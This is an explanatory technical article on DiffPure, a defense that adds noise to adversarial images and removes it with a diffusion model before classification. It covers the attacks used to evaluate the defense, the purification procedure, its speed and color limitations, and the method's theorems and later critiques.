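# DiffPure: Purifying Adversarial Images with a Diffusion Model

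## Adversarial images, purification and diffusion models

DiffPure is a defense for image classifiers, the programs that sort photographs into categories such as "frog" or "truck". It is meant to protect them from adversarial examples, which are images that someone has altered slightly to make the classifier get them wrong. DiffPure adds random noise to an incoming image, removes the noise with a diffusion model (a neural network of the kind that generates pictures) and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. Nie, Guo and colleagues at NVIDIA and Caltech introduced the method in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022). They reported that the classifier still got about 70% of test images right under attack on a standard benchmark, but several later groups measured 45 to 53% on the same benchmark. Understanding that gap requires some background on how researchers attack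 classifiers and how diffusion models work.

### What the attacker may change

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adversarial example as an altered image that is close to the original under some measure of distance but that the classifier labels incorrectly. Without the limit on distance, an attacker could simply replace a picture of a frog with one of a truck. Researchers therefore fix a threat model, which states what the attacker may change and by how much. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) writes it as the set of all valid images z with d(x, z) ≤ ε, where x is the original, d the distance and ε the attacker's budget.

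Most papers use one of two distances to limit the attacker's changes. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single color value. Computers store these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and classifiers usually work with them rescaled to between 0 and 1, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to eight levels. That is the usual ℓ∞ budget on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten categories. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs and a thousand categories, the usual budget is 4/255. The ℓ2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and its usual budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 color values, so an attacker who spreads this budget evenly can change each one by only about 2.3 levels, but one who puts it all on a single value can change that value by half its range. The two budgets allow different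 images, and a classifier that withstands attacks under one may well fail under the other.

A threat model also covers what the attacker knows. In the white-box setting that Athalye and colleagues use, the attacker knows the classifier's architecture and weights and the full design of the defense, but not the random numbers the defense will draw. An adaptive attack is one built with this knowledge against a specific defense.

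Researchers evaluate a defense by its standard accuracy, the share of clean images that the system classifies correctly, and its robust accuracy, the share it still classifies correctly under attack. Nie and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of zero for unprotected classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

Robust accuracy depends on the attack used to measure it. One successful attack is enough to break a defense, as Athalye and colleagues point out, so its defender would have to show that no attack can succeed. Every published robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound that a better attack may lower.

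### Training the classifier or cleaning the image

Most white-box attacks follow gradients. The gradient of the classifier's loss (a number that grows as the classifier becomes more wrong) shows which way to nudge each color value to do the most damage. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the basic version. It repeats one update many times:

x ← P( x + η · sign ∇ₓ L(f(x), y) )

Here f is the classifier, y the true label, L the loss and η the step size. P projects the image back into the permitted set whenever a step leaves it. The sign appears in the ℓ∞ version, where only the direction of each change matters.

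Adversarial training turns this attack into a lesson. Ordinary training picks the classifier's weights θ to make the loss small on clean images. Adversarial training makes it small on the worst image within the budget:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

The inner maximum cannot be computed exactly, so in practice PGD approximates it during training. Adversarial training has held up unusually well. When Athalye and colleagues attacked nine defenses from one conference, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier kept 47% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), and they could not invalidate the claims made for it.

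Adversarial training protects mainly against attacks similar to the one used in training. In a comparison that Nie and colleagues compiled from earlier work, a CIFAR-10 classifier trained against ℓ∞ attacks kept 49.0% accuracy under ℓ∞ attack, but 19.2% under an ℓ2 attack with perturbations limited to size 1. It kept 4.8% under StAdv, which distorts the picture's geometry instead of adding to its color values. A classifier trained on StAdv kept 53.9% against StAdv and almost nothing against the other two. Adversarial training also usually takes more computation than ordinary training, and has to be repeated for each new threat.

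Adversarial purification defends an existing classifier f without changing it. A generative model g, which has learned what ordinary images look like, first cleans the input x, and f then labels the result, so the whole system computes f(g(x)). The generative model trains only on clean images, so the defense doesn't require choosing an attack in advance. The same purifier can also work with any number of classifiers. However, the combined system is more complicated to attack, and therefore to test.

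### When gradients mislead

PGD needs useful gradients to find adversarial examples. If a defense disrupts them, the search can stall and the defense scores well, even though adversarial examples may still exist near the image. Athalye and colleagues call this effect obfuscated gradients. Operations without usable derivatives, or numerical instability, can make the gradient missing or wrong. If the defense is random, the gradient from one run is valid only for that run. A long chain of network evaluations can also make the gradient vanish or explode. A defense can cause these problems unintentionally, and a purifier that runs a generative model for many random steps is susceptible to all of them. Seven of the nine defenses in the study relied on obfuscated gradients, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of those completely and one partially.

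Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) is a way to attack defenses with parts that are hard to differentiate. The attacker runs the defense unchanged but replaces the hard part with a simple approximation when computing the gradient. A purifier returns an image close to its input, so the identity function is a natural approximation. The attacker then computes the classifier's gradient at the purified image and uses it to update the unpurified one. Each step is slightly inaccurate, but the errors often matter little over many steps.

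Expectation over transformation (EOT) is a method for attacking randomized defenses. The attacker runs the defense several times on the same image, averages the gradients and uses the result to update the image. This average approximates the gradient of the defense's average behavior. One defense, which randomly resized and padded ImageNet images, kept 32.8% accuracy in the strongest test in its original evaluation. Athalye and colleagues used EOT to reduce that accuracy to zero.

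Researchers who knew about these tools have still made mistakes. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, circumvented thirteen defenses whose creators had all attempted adaptive evaluations. One defense randomly masked parts of the image and then reconstructed it. Its creators had used BPDA but had not averaged over the randomness, and an attack combining BPDA with EOT reduced its robust accuracy below that of adversarial training alone.

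Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with nothing to tune, so that testers would not have to make such choices. Two are versions of Auto-PGD, which shortens PGD's steps when progress slows, and they maximize different losses. FAB looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and Square Attack searches at random without gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. On 49 published models without random components, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in every case but one, and in 13 cases the drop exceeded ten percentage points. The suite is still in common use, for example in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026).

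Two versions of AutoAttack matter for DiffPure. STANDARD runs the four attacks and suits defenses that always give the same answer for the same image. RAND, which is meant for random defenses, runs only Auto-PGD, with two different losses, and averages each gradient over 20 runs by default. FAB is poorly suited to random defenses because it stops at or just past the classifier's decision boundary, where a small random variation can undo the error.

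Most purifiers before DiffPure did badly once attackers had these tools. PixelDefend used an autoregressive model, which builds an image value by value and can assign a probability to any picture, and searched near the input for a more probable image. Its creators claimed 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, which Athalye and colleagues cut to 9% with BPDA. Defense-GAN replaced the input with a similar picture from a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator trained in competition with a network that tells real images from generated ones. On handwritten digits, Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own outputs, which a perfect version of the defense would have left unchanged, but their attack on the actual, imperfect version succeeded only 45% of the time. Other groups used energy-based models, which assign low energy to realistic images and clean a picture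 by moving it toward lower energy with some random noise. For one of these, JEM, Croce and Hein measured 9.9% robust accuracy, where its creators had reported 47.6%. ADP, a purifier that used a score network, a close relative of a diffusion model, kept 66.9% under BPDA. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, reduced that to 33.5% by taking gradients directly through the purifier. The best adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model in Croce and Hein's survey, which had extra training data, kept 59.5%. Nie and colleagues attributed the purifiers' shortfall to GANs reproducing only part of the variety in real images, energy-based models producing poor samples, and the purifiers lacking the right kind of randomness. That may be so, but weak testing had initially hidden much of the shortfall. As with ADP, even testing with BPDA can overstate a defense's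 robustness when better gradients are available.

### Diffusion models

Diffusion models looked like a way past the weaknesses of the older generators, since by 2022 they produced better and more varied images. A diffusion model has two halves: a fixed process that turns images into noise, and a learned process that turns noise back into images. DiffPure uses the formulation by Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*. A stochastic differential equation, or SDE, describes how something changes over time when part of the change is random. For the noising half, DiffPure takes the variance-preserving SDE, or VP-SDE:

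dx = −½ β(t) x dt + √β(t) dw

Here x is the image as a list of numbers, t runs from 0 (clean) to 1 (noise), and dw is a small increment of Gaussian noise. The first term shrinks the image toward zero while the second adds noise. They balance so that data with a variance of one keeps that variance throughout, which gives the equation its name. The noise schedule β(t) controls how quickly both happen. Song and colleagues increase it linearly from 0.1 to 20, so the noise is added slowly at first and then faster.

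Nobody has to simulate this equation step by step, because the noisy image at any time has a closed form:

x(t) = √α(t) · x(0) + √(1 − α(t)) · ε, where α(t) = exp( −∫₀ᵗ β(s) ds )

and ε is standard Gaussian noise. With the schedule above, the picture at t = 0.1 still has 95% of its original strength, under noise with a standard deviation of 0.32. At t = 0.5 it has 28%, and at t = 1 less than 1%, which is noise for all practical purposes.

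The process can also run backward. Song and colleagues build on a 1982 result by Brian Anderson, according to which the reverse of such a process is another SDE of the same type. For the VP-SDE it reads:

dx = −½ β(t) [ x + 2 ∇ₓ log pₜ(x) ] dt + √β(t) dw̄

Time now runs from 1 to 0, so dt is negative, and dw̄ is again a small amount of fresh noise. The new term, ∇ₓ log pₜ(x), is the score function. The density pₜ describes how likely each noisy image is at time t, and the score points in the direction in which that likelihood rises fastest. Following it moves a noisy image toward ones that look more like real images with the amount of noise expected at time t. A computer solves the equation in many small steps. Each step adds fresh noise, so two runs from the same noisy image produce different clean images.

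The density pₜ depends on the distribution of all real images, so nobody can write its score down. A neural network s(x, t) has to learn it, and the trick for teaching it is denoising score matching. Take a training image, pick a time t and add noise ε by the closed form above. The score of this noisy image, given that its original is known, is simply −ε/√(1 − α(t)). Training then minimizes the average of

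λ(t) ‖ s(x(t), t) + ε/√(1 − α(t)) ‖²

over images, times and noise, where λ(t) weights the different noise levels. Many originals could have led to the same noisy picture, and each would give a different target. The best the network can do is to output the average of those targets, and that average is the true score of pₜ. In plainer terms, the network learns to estimate the noise in a picture.

Many papers use an older, discrete version, the denoising diffusion probabilistic model or DDPM, which counts steps instead of measuring time:

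xᵢ = √(1 − βᵢ) · xᵢ₋₁ + √βᵢ · z, for i = 1, …, N

where z is fresh Gaussian noise. Typically N is 1,000 and βᵢ rises from 0.0001 to 0.02, which is the continuous schedule divided by 1,000. Song and colleagues showed that the chain turns into the VP-SDE as the number of steps grows, so t = 0.1 corresponds to step 100 of 1,000. A DDPM network usually outputs the noise ε where a score network outputs the score, but the two differ only by the known factor −√(1 − α(t)). The usual DDPM reverse pass is one way of discretizing the reverse SDE, fresh noise included.

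*Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (Song, Meng and Ermon, 2020) introduced DDIM, a sampler that works with an already trained DDPM network. At each step, DDIM estimates the clean image from the noisy one, then moves to the next, lower noise level by adding back some of the noise the network has just predicted, instead of new random noise as DDPM does. The same starting point therefore always leads to the same result. DDIM can also skip most of the steps, and with 20 to 100 of them it produced images comparable in quality to those from 1,000-step sampling.

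The continuous counterpart is the probability-flow ODE, an ordinary differential equation with no random term:

dx = −½ β(t) [ x + ∇ₓ log pₜ(x) ] dt

The ODE drops the reverse SDE's noise term and halves the weight on the score. With an exact score, the ODE and the SDE produce the same distribution of images at every time t, but the starting point of an ODE path determines the whole path. DDIM is closely related because its update is a simple numerical step along an equivalent ODE.

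In image generation, the choice between these samplers mostly affects speed and quality. In a purifier, it also affects how much randomness an attacker has to handle. With DDIM or the probability-flow ODE, the only randomness is the noise added to the input at the start. The reverse SDE also draws new noise at every denoising step, and an attacker using EOT has to average over all of it.

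## The purification procedure, step by step

DiffPure adds noise to an input image xₐ up to a chosen time t*, then denoises it by following the reverse SDE from t* back to 0 and passes the result to the classifier. It does not try to detect attacks, so clean and adversarial images go through the same steps.

### Adding noise

The noising half is a single calculation with the closed form of the VP-SDE:

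x(t*) = √α(t*) · xₐ + √(1 − α(t*)) · ε

The noise ε contains a separate random number for every color value. The only thing left to choose is t*. With the linear schedule β(t) = 0.1 + 19.9t, the integral inside α works out to

α(t) = exp(−0.1t − 9.95t²)

At t* = 0.1 the exponent is −0.1095, so α is 0.896 and the noise has a standard deviation of √0.104, or 0.322.

The noise and an attacker's budget have to be on the same scale to be compared. The diffusion model uses color values between −1 and 1, a range twice as wide as the 0-to-1 range in which papers state budgets. A budget of 8/255 therefore becomes 16/255, or 0.063, and the noising step shrinks it slightly, to 0.059. The standard deviation of the noise is more than five times as large. On the 0-to-255 scale, the attacker's 8 levels compare with noise whose standard deviation is about 43.

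Nie and colleagues set t* separately for each kind of test. The table gives their settings and the noise each one implies. The noise in color levels is relative to the image at its original strength, and the number of steps is for the denoising half of the procedure.

| t* | Test | α(t*) | Noise (standard deviation) | Noise in color levels | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.075 | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 budget 0.5; also BPDA with EOT | 0.939 | 0.248 | 33 | 75 |
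| 0.1 | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ budget 8/255; also BPDA with EOT | 0.896 | 0.322 | 43 | 100 |
| 0.125 | CIFAR-10, the same setting against ℓ∞, ℓ2 and StAdv attacks | 0.845 | 0.393 | 55 | 125 |
| 0.15 | ImageNet, ℓ∞ budget 4/255 | 0.788 | 0.461 | 66 | 150 |
| 0.4 | CelebA-HQ, ℓ∞ budget 16/255 | 0.196 | 0.897 | 259 | 400 |
| 0.5 | CelebA-HQ, ℓ∞ budget 16/255 | 0.079 | 0.960 | 435 | 500 |

CelebA-HQ contains high-resolution photographs of celebrity faces, and the classifiers in those tests decide whether a person is wearing eyeglasses or smiling. At t* = 0.5, the noise is more than three times as strong as what remains of the picture. The images can tolerate this much noise partly because they are large. Neighboring pixels in a large photograph carry much of the same information, so the same noise per pixel hides less of the content. This probably also helps explain why ImageNet images tolerate a higher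 t* than CIFAR-10 images, even though the attacker's ℓ∞ budget on ImageNet is half as large.

### Removing it again

The denoising half solves the reverse SDE, with the trained network s(x, t) in place of the true score. Two coefficients define the equation:

f(x, t) = −½ β(t) [ x + 2 s(x, t) ]

g(t) = √β(t)

The drift f sets the predictable part of the image's change, and the diffusion coefficient g sets the size of the random part. Because dt is negative, the term with x scales up the pixel values slightly, which reverses the shrinking that happened when noise was added. The term with s subtracts some of the noise the network estimates.

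Nie and colleagues solve the equation with the Euler–Maruyama method, the simplest one available, which treats both coefficients as constant during each step:

x ← x + ½ β(t) [ x + 2 s(x, t) ] Δt + √(β(t) Δt) · z

Here z is fresh Gaussian noise, and t falls by Δt after every step. The step size Δt is 0.001, as in a DDPM with 1,000 steps. Starting from t* = 0.1 therefore takes about 100 steps, and each step runs the network once. When Nie and colleagues reduced the step size to 0.0001, robust accuracy barely changed.

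In the first step, from t = 0.1, β is 2.09. The image grows by about 0.1%, and the score term removes about 2% of the noise if the network's estimate is accurate. This lowers the noise's standard deviation of 0.322 by about 0.006. The random term then adds new noise with a standard deviation of 0.046, but the total still falls to 0.319 because independent noises combine through their squares. The added noise shrinks over the following steps, reaching a standard deviation of about 0.011 in the last ones, or between one and two color levels.

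With an exact score and very small steps, the reverse SDE would end at a random draw from all the clean images that could have led to x(t*), with likelier originals turning up more often. Nie and colleagues accordingly describe the whole procedure as sampling from

p(x | xₐ) = ∫ p(x | x(t*)) p(x(t*) | xₐ) dx(t*)

The first factor under the integral is the denoising half and the second is the noising half. The input xₐ appears only in the noising half, so the result depends on the original only through what is still visible in x(t*). The diffusion model fills in the rest with plausible detail. If t* is too small, traces of the attack remain, and if it is too large, the model may fill in a different object. Nie and colleagues support this trade-off with two theorems.

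The classifier then labels the purified image as it would any other. In the standard setup, DiffPure purifies the image once per prediction. On CIFAR-10 at t* = 0.1, this uses about 310,000 random numbers, 3,072 for the initial noise and another 3,072 for each of the 100 steps. A second run on the same image can therefore produce a different label.

### Models and settings

DiffPure needs no training of its own. Nie and colleagues downloaded diffusion models that other groups had released publicly, and their code repository lists the sources. For CIFAR-10, they used a model by Song and colleagues (*cifar10_ddpmpp_deep_continuous*). For ImageNet, they used the unconditional 256-by-256-pixel model from OpenAI's Guided Diffusion release. An unconditional model receives no information about the picture's category. A purifier needs this kind of model because it runs before the classifier has determined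 the category. For CelebA-HQ, they used a DDPM trained on faces.

The classifiers were also ordinary. They included two sizes of WideResNet, a common convolutional network, for CIFAR-10 and, for ImageNet, DeiT-S, a vision transformer whose architecture is quite different from WideResNet's.

Only the setting t* depends on the attack. On CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues used 0.1 against ℓ∞ attacks and 0.075 against ℓ2 attacks. In practice, a defender would not know which to expect and would have to choose one value. The test with t* = 0.125 is closer to that situation because it used a single value against three kinds of attack.

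### SDEdit and two similar defenses

Meng, He and colleagues (2021) had already used this procedure to edit images in *SDEdit*. A user of SDEdit paints a few rough strokes of color or pastes a piece of one photograph into another. The program adds noise to this picture and runs the reverse SDE to produce an image that looks like a real photograph. Earlier SDE-based image generators had started from pure noise at t = 1, but Meng and colleagues pointed out that the reverse SDE can start from any intermediate time. Nie and colleagues acknowledge the similarity, and they took their face model from SDEdit's code release.

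The two methods also step through the reverse SDE in almost the same way. For the variance-preserving case, SDEdit's update is

x ← ( x + β(t) Δt · s(x, t) ) / √(1 − β(t) Δt) + √(β(t) Δt) · z

When the step is small, dividing by √(1 − βΔt) is nearly the same as multiplying by 1 + ½βΔt, so the formula reduces to the Euler–Maruyama step above. Meng and colleagues list the same schedule, with β from 0.1 to 20, for the models of Song and colleagues and for the original DDPMs. The Guided Diffusion models start from the same two values and learn to rescale the variance. The noise levels in the table should therefore hold for all three datasets.

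SDEdit differs mainly in how much noise it needs. Meng and colleagues report that more noise makes the picture more realistic but less faithful to the user's sketch. For reasonable sketches, they found that starting times from 0.3 to 0.6 work well. At those times the input has between 63% and 16% of its strength left, far less than in DiffPure's CIFAR-10 tests. The model has to change colored strokes a lot to make them look like a photograph, whereas an adversarial example is already a photograph with small errors. Meng and colleagues also suggest asking the user whether the result should be more realistic or more faithful, and adjusting the starting time until the user is satisfied. In purification, no user judges the result, so t* has to be fixed in advance.

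Two other groups proposed similar defenses in 2022, the year DiffPure appeared. Blau, Kawar and colleagues described one in *Threat Model-Agnostic Adversarial Defense using Diffusion Models* (2022). Their CIFAR-10 version adds noise up to step 140 of 1,000, which under the linear schedule gives a standard deviation of 0.43, somewhat more than in DiffPure's main tests. It then denoises with a variant of DDIM that mixes some fresh noise into each step. This variant visits only every tenth noise level, so it purifies an image in 14 steps, while DiffPure would take 140 from the same noise level.

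Blau and colleagues expect the method to work because the added noise is much larger than the perturbation and "overshadows the adversarial attack". The figures above support this for any single color value. But the noise is independent at each value, while the perturbation is a coordinated pattern across all 3,072 of them, so adding up many noisy values along the pattern brings it out again. Suppose the attacker uses the full budget of 8/255 on every value and DiffPure adds noise up to t* = 0.1. A program given the original picture and the pattern could still detect the pattern at about ten standard deviations. A denoising network has neither, so this does not show that the defense fails. But the perturbation is still present in the noisy image, and the outcome depends on how the network and the classifier respond to it.

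The other proposal was *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification* (2022), by Wang and colleagues, usually known as GDMP. It follows DiffPure's basic procedure with two additions. One is that it repeats the purification several times, adding less noise in each round than DiffPure does. In one set of CIFAR-10 tests it ran four rounds of 36 noising and 36 denoising steps, and against BPDA with EOT it ran two rounds of 50. A 36-step round adds noise with a standard deviation of only about 0.13. On ImageNet, according to *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025), GDMP used one round with 45 noising steps.

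GDMP also adds guidance, which is meant to preserve the image's content. At every denoising step, the method compares the current image with a copy of the input noised to the same level, then moves the current image slightly toward that copy. The comparison uses either mean squared error or SSIM, a measure of structural similarity. Against an attacker who had full access to the classifier but not to the purifier, guidance raised GDMP's robust accuracy from 88.7% to 90.1%.

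That small gain did not hold up against a stronger attack. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* recounts that GDMP was most robust without any guidance when Lee and Kim took gradients through a shortened version of the purifier, with six denoising steps per round instead of 36. Unlike DiffPure, guided GDMP pulls the image toward a copy that still contains the perturbation, which may well bring some of the attack back.

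### Speed and color

Nie and colleagues name two major limitations of DiffPure. One is that it is slow. They timed the prediction for a single image on an NVIDIA V100, a data-center graphics processor:

| | No purification | t* = 0.05 | t* = 0.1 | t* = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 0.055 s | 5.12 s | 10.56 s | 15.36 s |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.062 s | 5.58 s | 11.13 s | 17.14 s |

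At the usual CIFAR-10 setting of t* = 0.1, purification makes a prediction about 190 times slower. The time grows in proportion to t*, because each step takes about a tenth of a second. Classifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images one at a time would take more than 29 hours. The ImageNet times are only slightly longer, although the images have 64 times as many pixels at the diffusion model's resolution. This suggests that much of the time is overhead from running a large network on a single image, which processing images in batches would reduce.

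Nie and colleagues conclude that DiffPure is unsuitable for real-time tasks. They expected faster samplers for diffusion models to help, and the 14-step version by Blau and colleagues indicates how much faster purification could be. The long computing time also affects anyone testing the defense, because an attack has to purify the same image repeatedly while searching for a perturbation. For this reason, Nie and colleagues measured robust accuracy on 512 images instead of the full test sets.

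DiffPure's other limitation is that it cannot defend against corruptions that change an image's colors, which Nie and colleagues attribute to diffusion models' sensitivity to color. A likely reason is that the noise added in the noising step is independent from pixel to pixel, so it mostly cancels out over a large area. In a CIFAR-10 image, which has 1,024 pixels, noise with a standard deviation of 0.322 shifts the average color by only about 0.01, so a tint across the whole picture remains almost unchanged. The denoising step is unlikely to remove the tint either, because a slightly yellow photograph is still plausible. The usual ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets are too small to allow a strong tint, so the main benchmarks do not measure this weakness.

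## What the theorems prove

DiffPure proves two theorems. The first describes how adding noise affects the distributions of clean and adversarial images, and the second bounds how far purification can move a single image. Both are relevant to choosing t*, but neither proves that the classifier will label a purified image correctly.

### Noise brings distributions together

The first theorem compares two distributions: p, which describes clean images, and q, which describes adversarial ones. After the noising SDE has run until time t, they have become pₜ and qₜ. The theorem measures the difference between them by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

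D(pₜ‖qₜ) = ∫ pₜ(x) log( pₜ(x) / qₜ(x) ) dx

D is zero when the two distributions, pₜ and qₜ, are identical, and larger when their samples are easier to tell apart. According to the theorem, D never grows as t increases, and it falls as long as pₜ and qₜ differ.

The proof starts from the Fokker–Planck equation, which converts an SDE for a single image into an equation for the density of all images. For the VP-SDE it reads

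∂pₜ/∂t = ∇·(hₚ pₜ), where hₚ = ½ β(t) [ x + ∇ log pₜ(x) ]

and qₜ obeys the same equation with its own score. Differentiating D and inserting both equations gives

dD/dt = ∫ ∇·(hₚ pₜ) log(pₜ/qₜ) dx − ∫ (pₜ/qₜ) ∇·(h_q qₜ) dx

Integration by parts then moves the derivatives onto the logarithm and the ratio. For this step, Nie and colleagues assume that both densities are smooth and fade quickly far from the data. The result is

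dD/dt = −∫ pₜ (hₚ − h_q)·(∇ log pₜ − ∇ log qₜ) dx = −½ g²(t) ∫ pₜ ‖∇ log pₜ − ∇ log qₜ‖² dx

where g²(t) = β(t). The last integral is the Fisher divergence, the average squared difference between the two scores. It cannot be negative, so D cannot grow. The terms with x cancel in hₚ − h_q, which means that the noise alone brings the distributions together and the shrinking of the image contributes nothing.

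The theorem holds for any two distributions that meet the assumptions. Photographs of frogs and trucks also become more alike as noise is added, so a falling divergence does not show whether the noise is removing an attack or the picture's content.

Nie and colleagues infer that there is a smallest t* at which the divergence drops below a chosen threshold. This inference also requires the VP-SDE to end close to pure noise, which it does. But the theorem gives no way to calculate t*, because the rate at which the divergence falls depends on the scores of two unknown distributions.

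The case of one known picture and its adversarial version gives an idea of the divergence's size. When both are noised to time t, the divergence is α‖εₐ‖² / (2(1 − α)), where εₐ is the perturbation. If the attacker uses the full budget of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image, this is about 52 at t = 0.1 and 0.5 at t = 0.5. The divergence between the whole distributions is at most the average of these single-picture values. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event differs between two distributions by at most √(D/2), where D is their divergence, so the bound is informative only when D is below 2. The single-picture value falls below 2 only when t reaches about 0.37, where the image has lost half its strength, while DiffPure's CIFAR-10 settings range from 0.075 to 0.125.

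Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, argue that the two distributions remain noticeably different at the values of t* that DiffPure can use. If noised adversarial images still look different from noised clean ones, a diffusion model trained on clean images is unsuitable. A larger t* would bring the distributions closer but damage the image, so they retrain the diffusion model on adversarial images. The figure of 52 is compatible with their argument but does not prove it, because it is only an upper limit.

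Even a divergence of nearly zero would not guarantee robust accuracy. The distributions describe images without their labels, so an attack that made the classifier mistake frogs for trucks and trucks for frogs could in principle leave the overall distribution almost unchanged. The attack could also succeed every time on some individual images even if the average difference is small. The theorem covers only the noising half of DiffPure, not the learned denoising network or the classifier.

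Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, tested whether similarity between the distributions explains robustness in practice. They used the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares two sets of images by the features a neural network extracts from them. Purification brought adversarial images closer to clean ones by this measure, but across purifiers and timesteps, a smaller distance did not consistently go with higher robust accuracy. The result doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about KL divergence, but it weakens the explanation that Nie and colleagues drew from the theorem.

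### How far purification can move an image

The second theorem concerns a clean image x, its adversarial version x + εₐ and the purified image x̂. It assumes that the norm of the network's score output never exceeds ½C_s. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖εₐ‖ + √(e^{2γ} − 1) · C_δ + γ C_s

where γ = ½ ∫₀^{t*} β(s) ds and C_δ = √( 2d + 4√(d log(1/δ)) + 4 log(1/δ) ), and d is the number of color values.

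The three terms are the attacker's perturbation, the random noise and the score network's contribution. The noise term includes noise from both the forward and reverse processes. Without the score, the reverse SDE would scale the image back up and add fresh noise. At the end, the initial noise and the fresh noise would each have a standard deviation of √(e^{2γ} − 1). A standard inequality for the length of a Gaussian vector then gives C_δ.

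For CIFAR-10, d is 3,072. At t* = 0.1, 2γ is 0.1095, so √(e^{2γ} − 1) is 0.340. With δ = 0.05, C_δ is 80.9, and the noise term is 27.5. The largest perturbation within a limit of 8/255 has norm 3.5 when color values are scaled from −1 to 1. Adding these two terms gives a bound of 31, even without the score term. An image at that distance could have every color value wrong by 71 of the 255 levels, so the bound is far too loose to determine the image's label.

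The score term is also substantial. An accurate network's score for a typical noisy image at t = 0.1 has a norm of about 170, so C_s must be at least 340, which adds roughly 19 to the bound. C_s may have to be considerably larger, because the same constant must hold at lower noise levels, where scores tend to be larger. The published proof makes a small error in this term by adding up the score's contributions as if each stayed the same size, although the reverse SDE enlarges them along with the image in later steps. Correcting this changes γC_s to (e^γ − 1)C_s, which is 3% larger at t* = 0.1 and twice as large at t* = 0.5.

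The bound is so loose because it adds the sizes of the noise and its removal as if they were separate errors, whereas in practice the score mostly cancels the noise. Liu and Wei measured the actual distances on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 8/255. Purification with the usual random sampler increased the average distance from the clean image from 2.2 to 7.3, converted to the scale used above. The final distance is about a seventh of the bound, but more than three times the distance before purification. Any benefit from purification therefore does not come from returning the image to the original. Liu and Wei found that the distance also increased with DDIM, on ImageNet, and when they replaced the attack with uniform random noise.

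The theorem does show the drawback of a larger t*. The noise term rises from 20.7 at t* = 0.075 to 34.6 at t* = 0.125. At t* = 0 the last two terms vanish, and the bound is the size of the perturbation, because the image has not changed. Judged by this theorem alone, the best choice would therefore be no purification. The benefit of noise appears only in the first theorem, which concerns a different quantity, so the two cannot be combined to calculate the best t*. Nie and colleagues had to find it by experiment.

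Li and colleagues object that DiffPure's bound is always larger than the perturbation, so it could never show that DiffPure removes an attack completely. For their own model, they prove a bound on the average squared distance that goes to zero as the training loss does. In practice, though, that loss can't reach zero, because different originals can lead to the same noisy image.

### Can an attacker steer the purifier?

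Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *DensePure*, worked out what an ideal reverse process would do. The authors included three of DiffPure's, but they still wrote that DiffPure's robustness came without a provable guarantee. In their analysis, the reverse process starts from the adversarial image xₐ, scaled by √α but without added noise. With the exact score, it produces an image x with probability density proportional to

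p(x) · exp( −‖x − xₐ‖² / (2σ²) ), where σ² = (1 − α)/α

It therefore favors images that are both likely and close to the input. Xiao and colleagues then consider a purifier that always returns the image with the highest density. Such a purifier prefers the correct image x₀ to an image x′ from another class exactly when

(xₐ − x₀)·(x′ − x₀) < σ² log( p(x₀)/p(x′) ) + ½‖x′ − x₀‖²

If both images are equally likely, the attacker has to move the image more than halfway from x₀ to x′. If the correct image x₀ is more likely, this boundary is farther from x₀, and more noise increases the shift. The purifier returns the right label if, for at least one image of the correct class, the attacked image falls on that image's side of the boundary with every image of every other class. Nobody can check this condition for a real photograph, because that requires knowing the density of all natural images.

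DiffPure also uses a learned score instead of the exact one. Xiao and colleagues relate the resulting difference to the network's training error and conclude that a well-trained model behaves almost like the ideal process. But that error is averaged over noised ordinary images, so it can be small even if the network makes large errors on inputs an attacker has chosen.

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, base their objection on this weakness. They argue that the score network is itself a machine-learning model with exploitable flaws, whereas many researchers had treated the purifier as a fixed filter that returns images to the natural distribution. According to their theorem, an adaptive attack optimizes the whole reverse process and "modifies" the network's parameters so that the purifier produces images the classifier gets wrong.

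The proof considers the probability of a wrong label, averaged over the purifier's randomness:

Q(x) = ∫ Pr(wrong label | x̂) · p(path | x) d(path)

A path is the sequence of images from the noisy one at t* to the purified image x̂. The path determines x̂, so the input x affects Q only through the probabilities of the paths. Kassis and colleagues rewrite Q as an average over the random noise and, assuming smooth functions, move the gradient inside that average. The attacker can therefore estimate the gradient with EOT, and by the central limit theorem the variance of an estimate from N runs is proportional to 1/N.

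This establishes that EOT with exact gradients follows the right direction, because it estimates how a small change to the input would change the chance of a wrong label, including every effect of that change on the reverse process. This is a good reason to use exact gradients when testing DiffPure.

The claim about modified parameters is an interpretation, since the network's weights stay the same throughout the attack. Kassis and colleagues write the weights as θₓ to show that the network's behavior depends on its input, but that is true of any function. The proof doesn't rely on any error in the score network, so it would work equally well with a perfect score. Even the ideal process of Xiao and colleagues depends on xₐ, so an attacker can influence it.

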